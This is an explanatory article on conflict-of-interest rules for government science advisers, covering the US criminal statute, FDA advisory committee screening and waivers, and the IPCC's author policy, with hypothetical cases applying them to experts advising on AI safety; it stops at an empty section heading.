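# Conflict-of-interest rules for government science advisers and their application to AI safety experts

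## What is a conflict of interest in government advice?

Conflict-of-interest rules for science advisers are laws and policies that limit who may advise a government, and on which questions, when an adviser stands to gain from the advice. Governments regularly need expertise that their own staff lack, so they seek it from universities, hospitals, companies and charities. The people who know most about a new drug or a reactor design have often worked for the firm that makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has conflict-of-interest rules for the outside experts who review medicines. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has them for its authors, and nuclear regulators have them for their advisory committees. Governments that now seek advice on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty,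 with much less experience of it.

### The definition

The usual starting point is a definition by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Thompson thought people used the term without having analyzed it. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain.

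In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, published a report on conflicts of interest in medicine. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* draws on Thompson's work but defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence, rather than a tendency. This small change is useful because nobody has to show that a secondary interest has swayed anyone, only that experience and social science give reason to expect that it might.

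In government advice, the primary interest is whatever the government sought the advice for, such as an accurate judgment of whether a drug is safe. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favors to friends and colleagues. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies still concentrate on money. The committee's reason was that money is easier to measure and regulate fairly, and it expressly did not claim that money corrupts people more than ambition does.

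Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judged by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could follow. Influence is more likely when the interest is large relative to what people in that profession normally earn, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. A seat on a company's advisory board is therefore a more serious conflict than a fee for one talk. The possible harm grows with the number of people a decision affects and shrinks if independent reviewers check the decision.

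### Why a conflict is no accusation

People often feel insulted when they learn that they have a conflict of interest. The committee responded that the finding is a judgment about the situation, not the person. An adviser who owns shares in a company under review has a conflict from the day of appointment, even if all their advice turns out to be sound.

Someone in that position may ask to be judged on their record and reputation. But outsiders can rarely establish motives, because expert work consists of many small judgments, and a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. A better reply is that the advice should be judged on its merits, whatever the adviser's finances. The National Academies committee disagreed, arguing that most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, that those who can may do so only after the damage is done, and that even correct decisions may not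 be accepted if they come from people with a visible stake. For government advice, the first point seems the most important, because an agency that could easily check the advice would have little need for the adviser.

Critics still object to conflict-of-interest rules, and the report's opening chapter, the National Academies' *Introduction*, sets out their case. They argue that abuses are rare, that the rules burden an honest majority and block useful work with industry, and that a financial tie does not prove a distorted judgment. They add that the attention to money distracts from career ambition and intellectual bias. The committee replied that financial interests are easier to identify and that investigations after the fact are difficult and costly for everyone involved. That is a decent reason to begin with money, but it does not show that money is the larger problem.

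The committee also objected to rules against the mere "appearance" of a conflict. It argued that all conflicts concern appearances, because outsiders cannot see motives, and that a separate category of apparent conflicts invites loose accusations from people who know little about the case. US federal rules are nonetheless meant to protect government from "actual or apparent" conflicts, and officials must consider how an adviser's role would look to a reasonable person.

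### Conflict and bias

The committee mostly used "bias" to mean the distorted judgment that a conflict can produce. In rules for advisers, the word often means a settled point of view on a question, which the IPCC and others distinguish from a conflict of interest. A hydrologist who has concluded over thirty years that large dams do more harm than good has a bias about dams, while one who holds a contract to build a dam has a conflict of interest, though one person could easily have both.

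Officials deal with one person's conflict of interest by changing what that person owns or takes part in, whereas they can balance points of view across a group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on outside committees that advise US agencies, requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) explains. There is good reason not to disqualify experts for strong views, since they usually hold them because they have studied the subject, and a panel of people without opinions would probably know little about it.

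A scientist whose reputation rests on a particular claim has something to lose if the claim fails. Recognition counts as a secondary interest under the 2009 definition, but conflict-of-interest rules seldom cover interests of this kind.

### The tools

Officials have six main tools for managing conflicts of interest, ranging roughly from mild to severe. Disclosure means advisers report their interests, either confidentially to officials or to the public. The National Academies called it a critical but limited first step, since someone still has to evaluate the information and act on it. Recusal means an adviser takes no part in matters where they have an interest. A waiver lifts that restriction by officially permitting an adviser to take part despite a conflict, with the reasons on record.

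Divestment means selling or giving up a holding to end the conflict. A cooling-off period is a fixed time required between working for an interested company and acting on its affairs in government, or the reverse. It suits ties that nobody can sell, such as loyalty to former colleagues. Exclusion means that the person does not get the appointment. These measures are only roughly in order from least to most burdensome. For a founder whose whole wealth sits in one company, selling the shares would be a far greater burden than staying off a committee.

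### The US criminal statute

Most of the American rules rest on a criminal law that Congress added in 1962, the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), or 18 U.S.C. 208. It forbids officers and employees of the executive branch to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part, so an adviser who never signs a decision can still break the law. Until 1989 the section set the penalty at a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. It now refers to a general section on penalties.

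The adviser's own money is only part of what counts. The law imputes to the adviser, which means that it treats as the adviser's own, the financial interests of:

- a spouse or minor child;
- a general partner in a business;
- an organization that the adviser serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee;
- any person or organization with whom the adviser is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about a future job.

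The prohibition applies only to a "particular matter". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines this as deliberation, decision or action that focuses on the interests of specific persons or of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies is a particular matter, but a change in safety rules for every employer in the country is not. Work on one section of a proposal can be a particular matter even when the whole proposal is not, such as a section that caps prescription drug prices in a broad health care reform proposal. *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014), a handout from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, sorts government business into three tiers: broad matters, matters that focus on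 a class such as an industry, and matters with named parties. Section 208 covers the last two, and some exemptions depend on the tier.

The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant, but the causal link must be close and the possibility of an effect must be real. The regulation gives the example of a university researcher on a committee that reviews a company's heart device. The same company pays the university to help develop a kidney device. The researcher may take part because the heart device review will not affect the university's contract. If the committee turns to the kidney device, and its comments would require the university to do more testing, the university's interest is treated as the researcher's own.

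Some interests are exempt because they are too small or remote. An adviser may hold any amount in a diversified mutual fund. Under the 2009 text, an adviser, spouse and minor children could also own a combined total of up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in the companies that were parties to a matter. This exemption did not cover stock in companies that had not listed their shares.

Besides the exemptions, the United States Code allows two kinds of individual waiver. For any employee, the appointing official may decide in writing, in advance and after full disclosure, that the interest is not substantial enough to affect the person's work. For a member of an advisory committee, the official may instead certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. An adviser with a large stake could not plausibly get the first waiver but might well get the second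 if their expertise is scarce. The public can obtain a copy of either waiver on request, although the agency may withhold some details. Recusals leave less of a record because employees who step aside generally do not have to put it in writing.

### Employees for a few days, and spokespeople

Most outside experts on US committees serve as either special government employees or representatives. Special government employees work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. Section 208 applies to them in full, and those on advisory committees file financial disclosure reports. Representatives speak for an outside group, such as an industry, a labor union or an environmental organization. They are not government employees, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest.

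The government expects a special government employee to give an independent personal judgment, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it expects a representative to bring a particular bias. This distinction is reasonable, since a trade association's delegate who argues for the association misleads nobody. But if the law creating a committee does not specify its members' status, agency officials choose it, and the same company scientist could face criminal liability as a special government employee but no conflict review as a representative. The arrangement depends on officials choosing honestly and on readers of the committee's advice knowing whom each member represented.

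### AI advisers

AI safety institutes are public bodies whose staff test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and advise officials on the results. Examples are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AI advisory panels are groups of outside experts who write reports or comment on proposed rules. The companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs. The institutes test the labs' products, and the panels advise on rules that would bind the labs. The labs are also the main employers of the relevant experts. Few universities have the computing power and money to train such a model, so people with first-hand experience of it tend to work at a lab, have worked at one, or have a good chance of getting a job at one. Many have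 received part of their pay in shares or options, often in a company that is not publicly listed.

Four hypothetical advisers show how differently the rules can affect people in this small field. Suppose each joins a US panel as a special government employee, and the panel advises on mandatory safety tests for the most capable models. Only a handful of companies would have to run the tests, so the work seems to be a particular matter, like the meat-packing regulation.

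The shareholder owns shares in a lab, which is the clearest case under section 208. If the shares are not publicly traded, the exemption for small stockholdings does not apply, however few the adviser holds. Recusal would be of little use because almost everything the panel discusses affects the lab, so divestment seems the right remedy. If the shares cannot be sold, the agency has to choose between granting a waiver and excluding the adviser. Governments have already faced this choice with real advisers who held lab equity.

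The former employee left a lab six months ago and kept no shares, pension or promise of a job there. Section 208 probably does not apply. The Code of Federal Regulations has a similar example of an Environmental Protection Agency engineer who once worked for a waste company and will draw a fixed pension of $500 a month from it. Inspecting the company gives him no disqualifying interest, since his work will not affect its ability to pay the pension, but he should consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality. The remaining concerns about the former employee are loyalty to the lab and perhaps a grudge against it. A cooling-off period on matters involving the lab seems appropriate. Section 208 would apply as soon as the former employee began negotiating a return to the lab.

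The grantee works at a research institute that depends on gifts from a donor who owns shares in AI labs. The institute's financial interests count as the grantee's own because it is the grantee's employer, but the donor's do not because the statute does not include donors among those whose interests are attributed to an adviser. Strict rules could lower the labs' share prices, which could leave the donor poorer and reduce the institute's grants, but each step is uncertain and the legal test excludes effects that depend on speculative events. The case seems to call for at least disclosure, and possibly recusal when a matter concerns the lab in which the donor has the most at stake.

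The campaigner has argued in public for strict AI rules and has no financial stake in the outcome. This is bias, and none of the six tools fits it. Disclosure would add little, since the views are already public, and exclusion would punish the person for reaching a conclusion. An agency worried about the campaigner's influence would appoint other members who disagree, and it would do the same for an adviser who had argued in public that the labs need no new rules.

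## How does the FDA decide which advisers may take part?

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees of outside experts on drugs, vaccines, medical devices and tobacco. They meet in public to discuss questions such as whether the agency should approve a new medicine, and they often vote, but the FDA makes the final decision. Most standing members are special government employees, so section 208, the criminal statute on financial interests, applies to them. FDA staff screen members again before every meeting because each meeting affects different companies, so a cardiologist may be free to discuss one drug in March but not another in June.

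The fullest recent account of the screening is *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO studied the 17 meetings that the FDA's two committees on opioid painkillers held between June 2018 and May 2025. Only one member received a waiver, for a meeting on January 10, 2025, and that case shows most of the process.

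### One meeting from start to finish

In December 2024 the FDA announced in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal, that its Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee would meet in January to discuss condoliase, an injection for leg pain caused by a herniated disc in the lower back. The committee's charter provides for 11 core voting members, and the FDA can appoint temporary members when it needs expertise in a particular subject. One temporary voting member at this meeting was John Kirkpatrick, a physician.

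FDA staff have to identify the companies a meeting could affect, including the sponsor, which is the company seeking approval, and the makers of drugs that compete closely with the sponsor's product. Under *Procedures for Determining Conflict of Interest and Eligibility for Participation in FDA Advisory Committees* (FDA, 2008), staff sent each member a list of these companies with Form 3410, a confidential financial report. If a member named a relevant company that staff had missed, staff added it to the list and considered it for the other members too.

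The form covers investments, jobs, consulting, contracts and grants connected with the meeting's topic and held by the member, a spouse, a dependent child or a business partner. It also covers speaking, writing and expert-witness work from the past 12 months, and other relationships that might make the member look partial. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members report and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. This seems a real weakness, since the agency is unlikely to notice an interest that a member has forgotten or left out.

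Kirkpatrick owned stock in two competing firms, worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in total. Approval of condoliase could have reduced those firms' sales, so he probably stood to gain financially if the drug failed. Staff treat stock in a competitor as a possible conflict, just as they do stock in the sponsor.

When staff find a conflict, they can keep the member out of the meeting or seek permission for the member to take part. Members can also choose to stay away. In this case, the FDA gave Kirkpatrick a waiver because it judged that his interest was not substantial enough to affect the integrity of his service. Officials also judged his expertise necessary for public health and considered that the two holdings made up less than 5% of his investments outside real estate.

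The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to publish such a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with the type, nature and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. The FDA posted this one on December 23, 18 days ahead. At the start of the meeting, officials announced who had the waiver and why, and their statement went into the public transcript. At the other 16 opioid meetings, they announced that nobody had one. The committee voted in favor of the injection, Seikagaku's SI-6603. The FDA rejected it anyway, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

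The FDA is more lenient with people who speak at a meeting without belonging to the committee. Guest speakers, whom it invites to present scientific information, fill in a similar form. The agency can withdraw the invitation, or it can let a speaker with a conflict go ahead without a waiver if the speaker acknowledges the interest aloud. Of the 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made statements about their interests, which included consulting fees from drug companies. Members of the public need not disclose anything, but 109 of their 137 presentations included a statement, usually that the speaker had no relevant interests. A few speakers said the drug's maker had paid for their travel or lodging.

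### Which interests disqualify an adviser

The FDA no longer publishes the test its staff use, so no current guidance contains a dollar threshold. The 2008 procedure set out a step-by-step flowchart, but the agency withdrew it in 2019, planning to update it, and told GAO in July 2025 that a new draft was under review. GAO objected that the public could not tell whether the FDA was deciding these cases reasonably and consistently. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, accepted GAO's three recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open in May 2026. In July 2026 the FDA's online list, *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents*, still had nothing on how staff determine financial conflicts.

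Section 208 and its regulations still apply, so the old flowchart is probably a fair guide to how staff reason, even if its dollar limit has lapsed. In condensed form, staff asked:

1. Does the meeting concern a "particular matter"? One meeting on a template for recall announcements did not, because it concerned every kind of product the FDA regulates.
2. Will the matter have a direct and predictable effect on any organization's finances? Advice on approval or labeling ordinarily does.
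3. Does the adviser, or anyone whose interests the law imputes to the adviser, have a current interest that the matter will affect?
4. Does an exemption cover the interest?
5. Is the interest so serious that the FDA would never waive it?
6. Do the disqualifying interests of the adviser, a spouse and minor children add up to more than $50,000?
7. Does the committee need the adviser for "essential expertise", and does that need outweigh the conflict?

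An adviser with no affected interests, or only exempt ones, could take part and vote. An adviser with interests above $50,000 generally could not take part, even if their expertise was scarce, although the commissioner could make an exception in limited cases.

The FDA chose the $50,000 ceiling itself and described its policy as stricter than the law required. The 2009 exemption for small holdings covered up to $15,000, so an adviser with $30,000 in the sponsor's stock would have needed a waiver but, being under the ceiling, had some chance of getting one. For a continuing contract, staff counted one year's payments, so a consulting deal worth $100,000 over five years counted as $20,000.

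A flat ceiling is easy to apply but doesn't reflect how much the money matters to the person. Kirkpatrick's waiver relied partly on the share of his investments at stake, a relative measure closer to how the National Academies judged severity. By that measure, though, a wealthy adviser could hold more stock in an affected company than a poorer colleague and still look safe.

For an adviser's expertise to be "essential," losing it had to be more than an inconvenience, even if the committee could still function without it. In most cases staff were supposed to document a search for someone equally qualified with fewer conflicts, including among the members of other committees and the FDA's existing consultants. If the product was so widely studied that every qualified person had some connection with it or a competitor, that counted in favor of a waiver.

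### Grants to the adviser's university

Most of these experts work at universities or hospitals, and the law treats their employers' financial interests as their own. Large universities receive money from many drug companies. If every company grant to a university disqualified every professor there, the FDA would struggle to fill a committee.

Under the 2008 procedure, FDA staff first looked at what the grant paid for. A grant to study an unrelated product ordinarily did not count, even if it came from the sponsor, as in the example of the heart and kidney devices. A grant to study the product under review or a competing one could disqualify the adviser. Staff then looked at the adviser's part in the research. The FDA would not consider a waiver for the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the study, or for a department head who received salary or staff support from the grant,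 helped design the trial or reviewed its data.

Other members of the same university might still get a waiver, because the $50,000 ceiling counted only money belonging to the adviser and close family. A multimillion-dollar contract with the university did not by itself exceed the ceiling. This seems sensible to skeptics of blanket bans, but it seems generous to others because a professor may feel some loyalty to a company that pays for a colleague's laboratory.

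### Ties that only look bad

Some relationships fall outside section 208 but could still lead a reasonable person to doubt an adviser's impartiality. The FDA calls these appearance issues and explains them in its 2016 draft guidance, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations*. One example is a close relationship with someone who has a stake in the meeting. Some ties more than a year old can also qualify, whereas section 208 covers only current interests.

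For these cases the FDA issues an authorization instead of a waiver. Officials must find that the government's interest in having the member there outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of the agency's work. The FDA publishes waivers but keeps authorizations private because officials believe ethics regulations generally forbid releasing them. The drug center granted 87 authorizations in fiscal years 2018 to 2024 and 51 waivers over roughly the same period, so the public never learns about most of the ties that officials knowingly allow on drug committees.

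FDA officials may not learn about some of an adviser's ties. HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) describes a study by Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California and her colleagues, who examined nearly 240 meetings of 12 committees between 2013 and 2022. At nearly 40% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative had active ties to an advocacy group partly funded by drug companies. At one in ten drug reviews, the maker of the drug under discussion supported the representative's group. The representatives often had not disclosed these ties. The results show that self-reporting can miss many ties, but not that the money changed any votes.

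### The cap on waivers

Congress tightened the rules in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which added section 712 to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA had to improve its recruitment of advisers, focusing on people with fewer conflicts. Members with a disqualifying interest could take part only if their expertise was essential to the committee. Congress also capped waivers as a share of the members attending meetings. The cap started at 95% of the 2007 rate in fiscal year 2008 and fell by five points a year to 75% in 2012. For example, if 20 of every 100 attending members had received waivers in 2007, the cap in 2012 would have been 15 of every 100.

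In 2012 Congress removed the cap through the FDA Safety and Innovation Act. It also told the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews disclosed interests that do not disqualify members, which GAO found was more than 13 years overdue. As amended, section 712 in the U.S. Code (2018) also requires a review of conflict guidance at least every five years, so that the FDA has "appropriate access to needed scientific expertise". Congress had evidently come to worry about losing experts as well as about their financial conflicts.

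Good figures from before the cap are scarce. An earlier GAO audit of 83 meetings in 2004 and 2006 found that about 16% of panel members had at least one conflict-of-interest determination, according to The Gray Sheet's *Advisory panel conflicts*, though that may not be the same as a waiver rate. Two academic studies that GAO reviewed found that waivers on drug committees declined between 1997 and 2011 or 2012, and linked the fall after late 2008 to the 2007 act. From 2015 to 2024, when the cap no longer applied, the share of meeting participants with waivers ranged from zero to almost 4% a year.

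Waivers seem to have stayed rare after Congress stopped limiting them, probably in part because the FDA kept its own stricter policy, including the $50,000 ceiling, until 2019.

GAO's recent counts for the drug center's committees show large differences between fields:

| Committees | Meetings | Invitations to members | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids, June 2018 to May 2025 | 17 | 496 | 15 | 1 |
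| Cancer drugs, June 2018 to September 2024 | 26 | 673 | 57 | 24 |
| All 17 non-opioid committees, including cancer, June 2018 to September 2024 | 107 | 2,566 | 123 | 51 |

The cancer committee accounts for nearly half the waivers in the last row, probably because so many cancer specialists work on company trials. The number of recusals may understate how many experts the rules keep away, since staff have little reason to invite someone whose conflict they already know about.

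### The industry representative

The FDA also hears from companies through industry representatives, committee members who join the discussion but cannot vote. Federal law requires one on drug committees, and that person must represent manufacturers not directly affected by the matter under discussion. Like other representatives, industry representatives face no conflict review.

In practice, industry representatives share their thoughts alongside the other panelists but do not usually drive the conversation, according to MedTech Dive. Some committees limit them further. In July 2025, the conflict-of-interest statement for the cancer drugs committee barred the industry representative from "unseemly advocacy" and "undue influence" (Goldberg, 2025, *COI statement prohibits “unseemly advocacy,” “undue influence” by industry rep on ODAC*).

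Including industry representatives is useful because company scientists know things about manufacturing and trial design that academics may not. Although the representatives cannot vote, they can still persuade the voting members by talking with them before the decision, while an ordinary member of the public gets only a slot in the open hearing.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced that the agency would limit employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members. He said their membership "represents a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". Company employees could still attend meetings and present their views. The policy makes exceptions for seats that a statute requires and for rare cases in which only a company employee has the scientific expertise needed.

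The first exception covers most of the people affected. A 1997 law requires most of the industry seats, and the people in them already had no vote, so pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* predicted that the policy would have a limited effect. The policy did not address harder cases, such as professors with company grants or consulting contracts.

The fall in the number of meetings has probably mattered more. The FDA held 29 in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Lawrence (2026), *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. The investment bank Jefferies counted only seven in 2025, apparently using a narrower definition, and found that the FDA went against its advisers in three of them. It put the rate of disagreement between 2020 and 2024 at 16%. Committees then did not meet for about nine months, until the spring of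 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

The decline began before this administration. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* gives another count, in which meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to eight in 2021. About half of new drugs went to a committee in 2010, compared with 6% in 2021.

One official defended the latest drop by telling reporters that committees are slow and costly and that some members may have conflicts of their own. An HHS spokesman similarly complained about waivers for members with continuing company relationships. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the drug center, argued that public meetings matter most when political influence is possible. Three agency officials told Lawrence that new members now need White House approval, a step that career staff used to handle. Section 208 does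 not address that kind of pressure, because an appointee chosen for their political views may have no financial interest.

In 2025 the FDA also convened five "expert panels", which officials say are not advisory committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Two scholars at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital argue that the panels may violate the act (Craven, 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). It is unclear how the FDA chooses the panelists or screens them for conflicts. If an agency can get advice this way, careful screening of its formal committees protects the public much less.

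Committees were meeting again by the summer of 2026. In July a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits and safety, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before that meeting. On September 30 the FDA began a nationwide search for new members. It will give first consideration to voting candidates nominated by November 30, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026).

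### The four advisers before an FDA-style committee

If a committee like the FDA's had to advise on whether a lab may release a new AI model, with the lab in the position of a drug sponsor, the four hypothetical advisers would fare quite differently.

The shareholder would have to report stock in the sponsoring lab or a close competitor. Because only a few labs make comparable models, stock in one might well be a problem at every meeting. Under the 2008 procedure, a holding above $50,000 would generally have kept the shareholder out. A smaller holding would have needed a waiver, and officials would have had to look for someone equally qualified without a stake. The size of the holding would then become public. Staff would also have to value shares that may have no market price.

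The former employee would pass the section 208 test, but the old job would probably count as an appearance issue. Officials could still authorize the person to take part, and the FDA would not tell the public. A current employee of the lab would be unlikely to get a vote and could not easily serve as the industry representative, who must come from a part of the industry that the matter does not directly affect. In a field this small, a representative who meets that requirement might be hard to find.

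The grantee's case depends on where the institute's money comes from. Under the 2008 rules, the grantee could not have received a waiver if the lab had paid for a study of the model and the grantee had led it. A lab grant for unrelated work would ordinarily not have counted against the grantee. Here the money comes from a donor who owns shares in labs. The FDA treats a patient group's funding from the drug's own maker as an appearance issue at most, and the donor's tie is more distant than that. The grantee would probably take part, and staff might never learn of the donor's shares unless the grantee mentioned them.

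The campaigner would have no financial interests to report and could vote. FDA regulations do let officials remove a member for good cause, including a demonstrated bias that interferes with objective advice. A public record of supporting strict rules should not meet that standard without some sign that the campaigner would ignore the evidence. But the health secretary and the commissioner decide whom to remove, and they may have strong views about the product themselves.

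## How does the IPCC deal with its authors' interests?

The IPCC's authors are volunteers who read the published research on climate change and write long reports on what it shows, for governments to use in setting policy. Each round of reports takes five to seven years. For the current round, the seventh, governments and observer organizations nominated 3,771 people, and the IPCC's elected Bureau chose 664 of them, according to IPCC (2025). Many of them have jobs, grants or investments that climate policy could affect, but the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest rules until 2011.

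### Why there was no policy before 2011

In 2010, the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its authors, which was normal at the time. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of IPCC procedures by an international organization of science academies, found that two other large scientific assessments, on ecosystems and on biodiversity, had no conflict-of-interest or disclosure policies for their authors either. A code of conduct told members of some UN ozone panels to avoid conflicts, but they did not have to fill out a disclosure form. The IPCC's small secretariat followed the ethics rules of its parent organizations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. For its authors, the IPCC relied on publishing their affiliations and including a mix of perspectives.

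The pressure for rules grew out of a newspaper story about the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri. In December 2009 the Sunday Telegraph accused him of potential financial conflicts of interest, and the claim spread that he had made millions from advisory roles. He had advised companies including Toyota and Credit Suisse, but the accountancy firm KPMG examined his finances and found that the companies had paid The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), the nonprofit he directed (Harvey, 2010, *Climate chief cleared over payments*). National Geographic's *Pachauri Reflects on Cancun, Upcoming IPCC Reports on Renewable Energy, Extreme Weather* reported that his only significant income was his TERI salary of £45,000. *The Smearing of an Innocent man* (Monbiot, 2010) described him as "scrupulous to the point of self-denial". The Sunday Telegraph withdrew the article in August 2010, apologized and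 paid about £53,000 toward his legal costs.

The audit is good evidence that Pachauri did not enrich himself, even though TERI commissioned it. It does not quite settle whether he had a conflict of interest. Under section 208, the American criminal statute, a US official in his position could not have dismissed the payments by saying they went to his employer. The IPCC had no rule either way, so Pachauri had no procedure that could have cleared him before the story appeared.

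In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC. The immediate reason was an error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers in the IPCC's 2007 report, but several people also complained to the review committee that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy. They pointed to Pachauri's work for energy companies and the practice of authors assessing their own research. The committee did not investigate these claims because they fell outside its mandate. It argued that the IPCC has to protect public confidence in its independence because it gives expert judgments on questions of great importance to society.

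The committee recommended a "rigorous" conflict-of-interest policy for the IPCC's leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff. It suggested the US National Research Council's rules as a model, including their distinction between conflicts and strong points of view, and wanted the IPCC to consider how far authors would be reviewing their own work. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on Review of Procedures* (2010) reports that Pachauri agreed that day that a policy was necessary but insisted that industry had to stay involved.

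### What the policy requires

The IPCC's member governments adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in Abu Dhabi in May 2011 and added procedures and a disclosure form that November. They have amended it three times, most recently in 2024. The current text (IPCC, 2024) applies to the chair and other Bureau members, the professional staff who support the working groups, coordinating lead authors (who run chapters), lead authors (who write them), and review editors. It does not cover contributing authors, who supply material but do not have a decisive role in the drafting.

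Under the IPCC's policy, a conflict of interest is "any current professional, financial or other interest" that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organization. Authors must disclose anything that could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity, since it is a potential conflict. The policy excludes bias, so holding a view one believes to be correct, without standing to gain from it, is not a conflict. A conflict exists when someone could get "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions.

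These two descriptions do not fit together very well. The first is broad enough to cover an oil company's economist, whose objectivity a reasonable person might easily question. The second probably doesn't cover the economist, because it is much less clear that they would personally gain from a chapter on cutting emissions.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy counts only current interests. A pending job application counts, but the mere possibility of applying one day does not, and neither does a past job unless it could still reasonably affect the person's behavior. The policy sets no financial threshold. *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), by the IPCC group that drafted the policy, explains that roles in the IPCC vary too much for an exhaustive list of forbidden situations. It also reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) did not ask for declarations of holdings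 below $10,000, and that the Royal Society in Britain set its limit at £25,000.

The disclosure form covers employment, consulting, research support, investments, patents and expert testimony, as well as unpaid roles, such as a seat on an advocacy group's board, and who pays for IPCC travel. Authors can leave out diversified funds they do not control. They must also declare the relevant interests of employers, funders and close associates if these could seem to influence them unduly. The last question covers anything else in a person's background that others might see as affecting their independence. Like the FDA, the IPCC relies on people to report their own interests.

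The working group's bureau, a group of elected scientists, reviews authors' forms before the authors start work and again each year if anything changes. The IPCC's Conflict of Interest Committee reviews Bureau members' forms and hears difficult cases that a working group refers to it. Authors can also ask it to reconsider a decision. The committee consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts from the parent organizations. The 2011 task group had proposed five outside specialists, partly to keep the committee independent of the IPCC's decision-making. The reviewers the IPCC chose have the advantage of knowing the field, but they are also closely involved in choosing the authors and need them to finish the report.

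A reviewing body that finds a conflict must discuss with the author how to resolve it, for example by selling an investment or staying out of certain discussions. If the conflict cannot be resolved, the author normally cannot take part. The committee can make an exception, similar to an FDA waiver, for an author whose contribution is unique if the IPCC can keep the conflict from harming the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

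Everything else on the forms is confidential. The secretariat keeps the forms until five years after the assessment cycle ends and then destroys them. The public can see where an author works but not what the author declared or why the reviewers accepted it. When the task group made its comparison, the Royal Society, by contrast, let members of the public see its declarations by appointment.

### Why the IPCC balances where the FDA removes

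The IPCC's policy requires the people who select authors to look for a mix of expertise, perspectives and affiliations, so that one author's bias offsets another's. The FDA must also balance its committees, but it excludes some members as well, which the IPCC rarely seems to need to do.

One difference between the IPCC and an FDA committee is the kind of work they do. An FDA committee may vote in a single day on one company's drug, and the company's share price may depend on the result. An IPCC author spends years summarizing a large literature with a team, and outside experts and governments review the drafts. It is hard to trace any company's profits to one author's paragraph. Much of this work would probably not be a "particular matter" under American law, because it concerns whole economies rather than specific firms.

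The IPCC also depends on volunteers, and the task group worried that rules written for salaried officials would discourage scientists from taking part. The group's approach was also partly meant to avoid excluding business. The IPCC depends on governments too, which nominate many of its authors. Some of those governments own energy companies, so a ban on company employees would mean rejecting some of their nominees.

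The working groups did not all start with the same rules. In 2010, Working Group I, which covers the physical science, issued interim guidance that treated a lead author's seat on an advocacy group's board as a conflict of interest. Under the final policy, authors must disclose such a seat, which may or may not be a conflict. This change made the treatment of advocates more like that of company employees, which seems fair, but it also loosened the rules.

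Balancing works only if the other authors have the time, knowledge and influence to push back, and a coordinating lead author has more influence than most. The policy does not address this weakness, and it sets no limit on how many authors in a team may have a stake in the subject. The WHO's procedures, which the task group studied, allowed no more than half of a group's experts to have a declared interest and generally did not let those experts chair the group.

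### The Greenpeace scenario

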